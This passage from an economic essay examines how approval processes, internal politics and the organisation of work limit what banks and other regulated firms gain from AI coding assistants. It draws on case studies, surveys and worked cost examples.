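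The bank could charge the approver for delay, but the amount matters. The approver bears 2.5% of the bank's loss from an incident. If the approver also bore 2.5% of the cost of delay, which is £750 a week here, they would release this change but still hold back an equally risky one that earned only £500 a week. A flat penalty of £100 for each week's delay would lead the approver to release both, even though the bank should not release the second.

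Real penalties are similarly uneven. A regulator fined TSB's former technology chief, but one seems unlikely to fine a manager for adding a new field to a payment form a year late. But there is little evidence of how approvers respond. The boards in the FCA's sample rejected few changes, so fear of blame does not usually lead to refusals. It may lead to extra questions and postponed decisions, which an approval rate does not capture.

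The talk *DevOps and CAB* (Stanke and Elemary, 2023) describes the "friction and politics" that followed when Elemary, a consultant and the principal architect of the digital platform at the restaurant chain Wendy's, proposed changes to the company's approval board. Wendy's is not a regulated enterprise, but it has to follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because it is a listed company. Elemary did not blame the approvers, who were trying to reduce risk and had not designed the process. But Sarbanes-Oxley came up, and Elemary had often seen people use compliance to end a discussion.

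Elemary read up on the law and found that it did not require a board. Changes that took a day or two to build were taking at least three more days to release, and the company's technology chief accepted that this was a problem. But the auditor had certified the old process in wording that named a particular software tool. Changing that wording took two and a half months.

Wendy's then replaced the twice-weekly meeting with two approvals in a chat channel, and later let teams release simple changes without asking. For bigger changes, a team could post its plan, wait thirty minutes to an hour, and go ahead if nobody objected, so an approver could no longer delay a change by not responding.

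By the time of the talk, the team had made more than thirty releases in one month, and serious incidents had fallen from 13 in 2022 to two so far in 2023. Elemary helped run the project, and Stanke works for Google, which counted Wendy's as a customer. The teams were changing other things too, so the new rule may not explain the fall. A European bank would also struggle to present silence as the independent approval that the Commission's rules require.

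### Lobbying, vetoes and fixed budgets

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1990) describe influence costs, the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, when they succeed, and when the organisation sets up rules to stop them. They argue that central authority makes such costs unavoidable. A manager with the power to step in when it would help can also step in when it would not, so staff have a reason to lobby. The firm can limit the manager's power, but then it loses some useful interventions.

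Ten units of a bank might compete for a fixed technology budget of £20 million. Each could spend £50,000 of staff time on a stronger funding case and expect to win £200,000 from the others. If all ten do it, their shares stay the same and the bank has wasted £500,000. AI reduces the time needed to write a funding case, but the committee may then have more of them to read.

Giving several departments a veto replaces some of the lobbying with haggling. Milgrom and Roberts illustrate haggling with a game in which two people each demand a share of a dollar. If the demands total a dollar or less, each person gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Both can get stuck demanding the whole dollar, because neither gains by lowering their demand alone.

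When two sellers compete for the same buyer, nearly all the risk of failing to reach a worthwhile deal disappears. But a bank has only one fraud team and one compliance department, so a product manager who can't agree with them can't get approval elsewhere. If a feature would bring in £1 million, and each department wants £600,000 of new staff before it consents, the bank won't build it because the staff would cost £1.2 million. Milgrom and Roberts were writing about separate parties, whereas a senior manager inside a bank can settle the dispute, but that gives both departments a reason to lobby the manager.

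Fixed rules can reduce arguments between departments. De Beers avoided haggling over each rough diamond by selling the stones in boxes it had sorted itself, at prices it refused to negotiate. A bank can similarly approve whole categories of low-risk change in advance, so that departments don't have to discuss each one, though some changes will go live that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

A yearly budget is also a fixed rule, and it limits lobbying to one season. But an idea has to wait six months on average for the next round, and almost a year if it comes just after the last one. The invented bank's quarterly meetings cut the average wait to about six and a half weeks. Yearly funding can also lead teams to use up the time that coding assistants save. If a team finishes its year's work in June, its manager may prefer to add features rather than return the money, because a team that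 returns money is likely to get less next year.

### Work that crosses team boundaries

Firms told the FCA that dependence on other projects was their most consistent risk factor, and the risk grows quickly with each added dependency. If a project needs four others to finish on time, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, all four will be on time only 41% of the time. If faster coding raised each chance to 90%, the combined chance would rise to 66%. But a team that saves time may well spend it on its own targets before helping others.

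The firms were less worried about whether a project counted as "major", which the FCA thought might be because major projects get more sponsorship, resources and scrutiny. A sponsor can settle a dispute between departments, but a small change such as the payment field usually has no sponsor at that level, so it may wait a long time for an agreement that takes only minutes of anyone's time. The firms described risks to their projects, though, and did not measure the delays.

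The review also gives a reason to doubt that politics keeps firms from changing their rules. Most of the firms had used their current arrangements for governing changes for only six months to a year. Managers may be able to change approval rules fairly easily, or they may be rearranging committees without changing who can block a proposal.

### Decision rights and the return on technology

Research on earlier technology suggests that decision rights (who may decide what) matter. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, used data on individual American firms to test whether computers and new ways of working are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that also has the other. In an earlier version, they found that computers complemented broader jobs, more decentralised decisions and more self-managing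 teams.

If coding assistants work the same way, a bank that buys them but leaves every decision to committees will get less from them. However, the study was mainly about demand for skilled workers, and a later paper, *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, notes that the earlier study dealt with productivity only "more peripherally". Well-run firms may also be quicker to buy computers and to delegate.

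*Americans Do I.T. Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) partly gets around that problem by looking at takeovers. Workplaces bought by American multinationals became more productive in their use of IT, while those bought by other multinationals did not. The gain is therefore less likely to have come from the kind of workplace, though American buyers may have chosen sites that were about to improve.

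Bloom and colleagues attribute most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", including pay, promotion and dismissal. This is good evidence that management affects what a firm gets from its technology, but it provides little evidence about internal politics. A bank could manage people toughly by punishing failed changes even harder, which would make its approvers more cautious.

Managers can also set targets that make a new tool harder to learn. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers, in 27 pairs of teammates, at a large software company. Over about two months, the typical frequent user in these pairs used GitHub Copilot on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on five or six.

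Many developers told the researchers that managers expected more from them because they had the tool. Tighter deadlines left developers no time to learn it, so they went back to methods they knew. Miller and colleagues call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". The pattern resembles a firm cancelling its investment during the dip of the J-curve.

Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because both members of each pair had the same manager and the same code. One frequent user had set aside a day to experiment, while a teammate preferred to wait until others had found good uses for the tool. The study did not measure output, but its argument fits the customer-support company, where the gains came with accumulated use, not when a target was announced.

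Some employers go further than setting targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Similar pressure at a bank would require programmers to produce twice as much, while approvers would still be held accountable mainly for failures, so the two groups would have more to argue about.

### How long firms take to approve AI tools

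Getting permission to use AI can take a bank much longer than installing it. The best evidence is a case study by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (2026). In 2025 they interviewed seventeen leaders at a global financial firm they call FinCo.

Staff at FinCo began using unapproved AI tools in late 2022, which alarmed executives. The firm spent almost a year writing an AI policy with hundreds of stakeholders, and the policy was out of date by the time it was finished. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones once a quarter. A low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

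The monthly schedule explains little of that delay. A proposal ready on a random day would wait about two weeks for the next meeting, but six months is about six meetings. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, the committees could not keep up with the number of proposals. Risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams also each had their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them.

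Employees needed permission from both the legal team and a committee even to use the secure chatbot that FinCo had built for safe experiments. On the committees, people focused on risk outnumbered those who wanted to pursue new uses of AI. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and use of these tools spread more widely than before. The delay had therefore increased the risk that the committees existed to reduce, and the board ordered a redesign.

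FinCo is one firm, and its proposals covered many uses of AI besides coding. Broader surveys are consistent with long waits but are weaker evidence. In ModelOp's *2025 AI Governance Benchmark Report*, 56% of companies said a generative AI project took six to eighteen months to get from intake to production. Those months include build time, not all of the 100 respondents worked in regulated firms, and ModelOp sells AI governance software. *Banking insights*, from the consulting firm Grant Thornton, found that half of banking executives thought governance and compliance were already limiting AI's performance. Only 18% were sure their bank could pass an independent audit of its AI controls, so many of these banks seem to have controls that are slow and that their executives don't fully trust.

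Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) offers contrary evidence. In its survey of 135 senior bank leaders, banks with the most developed AI governance had fully introduced AI in five of ten business areas, more than double the number at banks with rudimentary governance. Banks' governance was weakest in organisational structure, which has more to do with who makes decisions than written policies do.

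Clear decision rights could well speed up adoption, but the link Deloitte reports is too large to be the effect of governance alone. Deloitte associates a ten-point rise in its governance score with ten percentage points more revenue growth, which would double the average bank's growth rate. Fast-growing banks may simply have more money to spend on governance. Deloitte also advises firms on AI governance, so it has an interest in the result.

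### When the argument is worth having

Many disputes that programmers call politics are honest disagreements. A fraud specialist who objects to a free-text payment field may know that criminals use such fields to send threats or false instructions, while the product manager knows how many customers have asked for it. TSB would have benefited from a dispute over its decision to test only one data centre.

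Faster coding may increase such disagreements. If a bank can build twenty projects a year instead of ten, the number of project pairs that could clash rises from 45 to 190. If 5% of pairs need the same test environment, compliance officer or space on a customer's screen, the bank has about ten clashes to settle instead of two. The extra projects are also likely to be ones that managers had ranked lower, whose value is easier to dispute. In ModelOp's *2026 AI Governance Benchmark Report*, two-thirds of firms had between 101 and 250 proposed uses of AI. A committee that received that many in a year and met monthly would have to decide eight to twenty-one at each meeting.

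Some disputes, however, exist only because programmers are scarce. If a team works twice as fast, two departments that used to fight over its time can both get what they want.

Managers can get honest disagreements raised earlier, though they can't remove them by changing incentives. In a survey of banks by the accounting firm EY, quoted in EMARKETER's *What banks have learned since deploying genAI*, 71% of respondents said they would have involved stakeholders earlier in their AI projects. Another financial firm that van der Meulen and colleagues studied put a risk officer in its data-platform teams from the first day. The officer could object while a design was still easy to change, and the platform later passed a full audit with no findings.

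## What coding assistants are worth to a regulated firm

A bank that can't afford every improvement at once, such as coding assistants and a risk officer in every development team, has to compare what each would bring in. Assistants can pay off through capacity, when the firm does the same work with fewer paid hours, and through speed, when a product earns revenue sooner or a compliance project finishes on time. They can also make it worthwhile to build things that used to cost more than they would earn.

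### Hours saved and hours used

Suppose a bank employs 1,000 engineers at $200,000 a year each, and they spend 30% of their time coding. If assistants halve their coding time, that frees 15% of the engineers' total time, which equals the work of 150 people, or $30 million a year in pay. At the customer-support company's April 2026 rate of $856 per developer a month, the AI bill would be about $10 million a year, leaving roughly $20 million.

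The bank gains that $20 million only if it stops paying for the freed hours or uses them for work of equal value. It must do this with about a third of the hours to cover the AI bill, and with more if coding is a smaller part of the job.

| Coding's share of engineers' time | Value of hours freed by halving it | Value left after AI spending | Share of freed hours the bank must use to break even |
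|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (DX's estimate) | $16 million | $6 million | 64% |
| 30% | $30 million | $20 million | 34% |
| 50% | $50 million | $40 million | 21% |

Extra checking also reduces the gain. If every hour saved on writing code adds fifteen minutes of checking, the $30 million falls to $22.5 million.

In this example, freeing 15% of engineers' time would let them produce about 18% more, well below the 46% estimated at the customer-support company. That company's gains were smallest in its older repositories, so a bank with decades-old code should not plan on 46%.

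The least painful way to reduce paid hours is to hire less. If one engineer in ten leaves each year, the bank could cut 150 posts in eighteen months without dismissing anyone. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), many executives expect to do something like this. The British firms surveyed that expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

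*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States about their plans. Scaled up to the whole economy, their answers implied that AI would remove about 111,000 jobs in finance in 2026. But the executives mostly expected clerical work to shrink, and they described AI as helping software and computing staff more often than replacing them. Banks may therefore be more likely to keep their engineers and find them other work.

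In a survey of 25,000 Danish workers reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), 85% of AI chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These figures don't show how much the other tasks were worth. Some users took on new tasks because of the chatbots, and about 35% of those tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

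### What earlier delivery is worth

Suppose a bank's project takes twelve months, with 10% of that time spent on coding and 40% on approvals, and each month of delay costs the bank $1 million. Halving coding time would bring the launch forward by 0.6 months, worth $0.6 million, while halving approval time would bring it forward by 2.4 months, worth $2.4 million.

| Type of project | Coding's share | Approvals' share | Gain from halving coding | Gain from halving approvals |
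|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 40% | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| More code to write | 20% | 30% | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Large replacement system | 50% | 15% | $3.0 million | $0.9 million |

If the bank can halve either coding time or approval time, it gains more by halving whichever is longer. But it may not be able to cut both by the same proportion. In the first project, cutting coding time by 80% is worth the same as cutting approval time by 20%, and a bank might find the 80% cut easier. Eliminating coding time entirely would gain the bank only $1.2 million, the same as cutting approval time by a quarter.

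Faster approvals may also let more faults through. If an outage would cost the bank $20 million, a rise of twelve percentage points in the chance of one would cancel the $2.4 million gain.

The $1 million a month may also be too high. A month's delay costs the bank that much if it loses those sales for good, perhaps because a competitor takes the customers or because the product will be obsolete on a fixed date. If the product will earn $1 million a month for five years whenever it launches, a month's delay only postpones the income, which costs about $0.4 million at an interest rate of 10% a year.

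Compliance projects are different because their value depends on meeting a deadline. Finishing 0.6 months sooner avoids the whole penalty for a project that would have been two weeks late, but does little for one that was already going to be two months early.

Comparing speed alone undervalues assistants, because they also free up hours. If the bank in the capacity example runs ten projects like the first one each year, assistants are worth about $26 million ($6 million from speed and $20 million from capacity). Halving approvals is worth $24 million, before the cost of redesigning them. With twenty projects, halving approvals is worth $48 million and assistants are worth $32 million. But if the bank uses only a third of the freed hours, the capacity gain barely covers the AI bill, and halving approvals is worth more than assistants however many projects the bank runs.

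### Projects that used to cost too much

A project that would cost $1 million and earn $950,000 is not worth doing. In the capacity example, assistants reduce engineering hours by 15% and AI spending adds back about 4%, so the project now costs roughly $900,000 and becomes worthwhile. But the bank makes only about $50,000 from it, and a $1 million project that would earn less than $900,000 is still not worth building. A saving of this size therefore makes few new projects worthwhile, and none of them is very profitable.

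Larger savings could let a bank consider many ideas it would previously have rejected. Itaú's one-engineer project used nine engineer-weeks instead of the planned seventy-two. On the same salaries, its cost would fall from about $277,000 to $35,000 before AI spending.

Coding assistants help least with small changes, because approvals cost nearly as much for a form field as for something bigger. The invented bank's payment field took about fourteen days of hands-on work, which comes to $11,200 at $800 a day. If an assistant halved the three days of coding, the bank would save $1,200 and still spend $10,000. A simpler process for low-risk changes would make far more small ideas affordable than a better assistant would.

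A program that AI makes cheaper to build still has to be maintained. *How in-house AI coding risks unexpected token, upkeep costs*, an American Banker article (Lee, 2026), reports that firms building their own software with AI are finding the costs higher than they expected. If a tool costs $50,000 to build and $20,000 a year to test, patch and keep within the rules, a bank spends $150,000 on it over five years, and AI may have reduced only the first $50,000.

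There is some evidence that firms gain more from AI when they use it to develop products than when they use it to cut costs. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives why their firms invested in AI and how it had affected revenue and employment. Firms that rated developing or improving products as very important reported productivity gains for 2025 about 0.8 percentage points larger than other firms in the same broad sector. Those that rated cutting labour costs as very important reported no clear extra gain. The same executive gave both the reasons and the results, so enthusiasm for AI may have inflated both.

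### Why the value of one step depends on the others

These calculations treat coding and approvals as separate. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of work in which every step has to succeed. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the theory to AI and gives the example of a drummer, for whom being mostly on the beat is not good enough.

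In the model, the quality of the finished product is the quality of each step multiplied together. Suppose a new feature is worth $1 million if the requirements, code, review, tests and release are all right, and nothing otherwise. An assistant raises the chance that the code is right from 90% to 99%. In a bank where each of the other four steps goes right 90% of the time, all four go right 66% of the time, so the assistant adds about $59,000 to the expected value of each feature (0.09 × 0.66 × $1 million). If each of those steps goes right 99% of the time, it adds about $86,000.

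The same multiplication applies to losses. If an assistant makes the code right 85% of the time instead of 90%, the first bank loses $33,000 per feature and the second loses $48,000. The quality of the tool therefore has a larger financial effect, good or bad, on a careful firm.

This applies more to requirements than to review. Good code is wasted if the bank has misunderstood what customers want. But good reviewers find faults in the code, so its original quality matters less.

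Gans and Goldfarb add that people can use the time a machine frees to do their remaining tasks better (*O-Ring Automation*, 2026). Suppose an engineer divides a week equally between coding and checking, and the quality of each task is the share of the week spent on it. Each task then has a quality of 0.5, and multiplied together they give a result of 0.25. If a machine does the coding and the engineer spends the whole week checking, the quality of the checking rises to 1, so the result equals the quality of the machine's code. The machine is therefore worth using if its code quality is above 0.25, even though the engineer's was 0.5.

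In a regulated firm, the engineer can spend the freed time on tests or requirements, but not on approving the same change.

The economist Charles Jones has used the related idea of weak links to explain why some countries stay poor. A factory with modern machines produces little if its electricity keeps failing. *GATE (2025)*, a model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes the same effect. The harder it is for one task to make up for another, the more the tasks AI has not automated hold back output. The model also lets workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

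The gain depends heavily on whether coders can move to other work. Suppose 100 people each work forty hours a week, and every software change needs one hour of coding and nine hours of other work. They finish 400 changes a week. If coding becomes twice as fast and about five of the ten coders move to other work, they finish 421 changes, or 5% more. If none of the coders can move, output stays at 400 and they have time to spare. A bank that separates its programmers from its testers, compliance staff and approvers is closer to the second case.

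The time AI saves also depends on the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes AI carrying out several neighbouring steps in one go, as a chain. Suppose a job has ten steps that take a person two hours each, AI can do five of them, and a person needs an hour to check AI's work each time it is handed back. If none of the five are next to each other, each needs its own check, and the job falls from twenty hours to fifteen. If all five are next to each other, one check covers them all and the job takes eleven hours.

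Demirer and colleagues conclude that it can be worth giving AI a step that people do better if doing so joins two chains of steps done by AI. They also find that workers are more likely to hand a step to AI when AI already does the steps beside it. In a bank, a required sign-off in the middle of a chain would split it in two. Moving the sign-off to the end could save time without removing the independent check, unless an early sign-off prevents a lot of wasted work.

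### What studies of whole firms have measured

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Three of the four surveys run through central banks. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and don't pay them, which should keep out impostors. About 69% of firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and the executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three years.

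The averages are rough because executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted every gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. If 12% of firms had small gains and the rest had none, the average would be 0.3%.

The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported larger gains. Their estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment implied that productivity rose 0.6% in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026. When the researchers asked directly about output per worker, the executives gave figures of 1.8% and 3.0%, according to the survey's *Internet Appendix* (2026). The researchers think the implied gains are smaller because revenue takes time to catch up with improvements in the work, as in the J-curve. Executives may also overestimate how much the tools help, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

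Humlum and Vestergaard used official records of pay and hours instead of executives' estimates. They linked these records to survey answers from workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, then compared changes in pay and hours between people who used chatbots and people who didn't. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the difference was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect above 2%. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported average time savings of 3%.

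The Danish study measured pay and hours rather than output, so the firms may have produced more with the same staff. It also ends in December 2024 and covers chatbots, which did far less of a programmer's work than today's coding agents do. For the 1,000 engineers in the capacity example, a 3% time saving would be worth $6 million, less than the AI bill at 2026 spending levels.

The clearest positive result comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 12,000 firms between 2019 and 2024 and found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. Productive firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms'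 adoption rate to predict the European firm's. The estimate could still be too high if something else, such as a boom in their industry, raised both AI use in America and productivity in Europe.

The gains were larger at medium-sized and large firms and at those that also invested in software, data or training, which supports the argument that AI needs complementary investment. But the survey asked about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together, so much of the 4% may come from older kinds of software.

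Two other American studies found positive effects. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains to knowledge that firms build up by working with AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), firms that used AI more broadly performed better, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. The broader users may have performed better simply because better-run firms adopt AI more widely.

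Some of these studies report results for finance, but none of them isolates coding assistants.

| Study | Gain found | What it shows about regulated sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | 0.29% over three years | British finance and insurance: 86% of firms use AI, with a gain of 0.3% so far and 2.1% expected |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 0.6% in 2025 | American finance: about 0.8% in 2025 and more than 2% expected in 2026 |
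| Humlum and Vestergaard | No measurable change in pay or hours | No significant effect for financial advisers or software developers |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 4% higher productivity | Excludes banks and insurers |

British financial firms use AI more than the average British firm (86% against 71%) but report the same gain. This is weak evidence that something in finance is holding back the benefits, because the gains are small, the categories are rough, and firms may use AI for many things besides software. The American executives reported slightly larger gains in finance than elsewhere, which suggests the opposite.

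A firm can also make large savings in software and only small gains overall. If the bank in the capacity example has 10,000 employees and cuts 150 engineering posts, its sales per employee rise by only 1.5%. If it keeps those engineers and their new projects have not yet brought in revenue, sales per employee do not rise.

### What follows for buyers and vendors

A bank deciding whether to buy coding assistants should first ask what its engineers would do with the time saved. If it has planned hiring it could cut, or approved projects ready to start, it can use that time soon. If finished code is already waiting for testers or reviewers, most of the time saved will be worth little until those steps can handle more. Reforming approvals is then worth more than the speed calculation suggests, because it also makes the time saved by assistants more valuable.

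The bank should also expect to spend more on some employees than on others, because light users at the customer-support company gained nothing. It can easily stop spending on AI if the gains don't appear, but a redesigned approval process takes longer to set up and to reverse. That is a reason to begin the redesign with a few low-risk kinds of change.

The value of the freed hours also limits what vendors can charge. If the bank used every hour freed in the capacity example, assistants would be worth up to $2,500 per engineer a month. If it used a third of those hours, assistants would be worth about $830, slightly less than the customer-support company was spending. If coding takes only 16% of the engineers' time and the bank uses half the freed hours, the limit is about $670. To charge regulated firms more, vendors would have to make coding much faster or save time on testing, review and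 documentation.

Most firms spend much less. The median large firm surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which would pay for only twenty-nine developers at the customer-support company's rate. Vendors therefore have room to sell much more, but firms that reach the higher rate will want evidence of a return.

A vendor's rising revenue does not show that its customers are delivering software faster. A vendor that charges by usage is paid when a programmer generates code, even if that code is released months later or not at all. Its sales to banks could grow quickly for a year or two and then stall when finance directors ask what they got for the money.

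### Forecasts that multiply task savings

Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth by multiplying the share of work it affects by the average saving on that work. In the capacity example, AI affects 30% of engineers' time and halves that time, so the firm saves 15% of its engineering costs. If engineers account for a tenth of the firm's costs, it saves 1.5% overall. Adding up similar figures for every industry gives a forecast for the economy.

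Such forecasts vary widely. Daron Acemoglu, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, estimates that AI will add at most 0.66% to American total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, or about 16% over ten years. The two measures differ slightly, but nowhere near enough to explain the gap. Both forecasts predate today's coding agents.

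Multiplying coding's share of the work by the fraction AI saves can give a good estimate even when steps depend on one another. In the example of 100 people, coding is 10% of the work and AI halves it, so the predicted gain is 5%. The actual gain is almost exactly that if the coders can move to other work, but zero if they can't. For a regulated firm, the weakest assumption is therefore that people move quickly to work of equal value.

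The method is even less accurate if forecasters assume that each later improvement will add as much as the first. In the same example, the first doubling of coding speed raises output by 5.3%, the second by 2.7% and the third by 1.4%, because coding takes up a shrinking share of the work. Bartolucci and Vivo add that such forecasts can overstate what organisations gain, because average savings leave out rework. Gans and Goldfarb similarly argue that adding up the tasks AI could do overstates how many workers it will displace, because automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable.

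Executives in British finance and insurance expect AI to raise productivity by 2.1% over three years, or about 0.7% a year. That is less than half the rate that Briggs and Kodnani forecast for the American economy as a whole. The executives know their own firms' approvals and old systems, but they answered before most of the AI progress of 2026, so their expectations may already be out of date. Forecasts were rising before then. In early 2025, British firms as a whole expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%.
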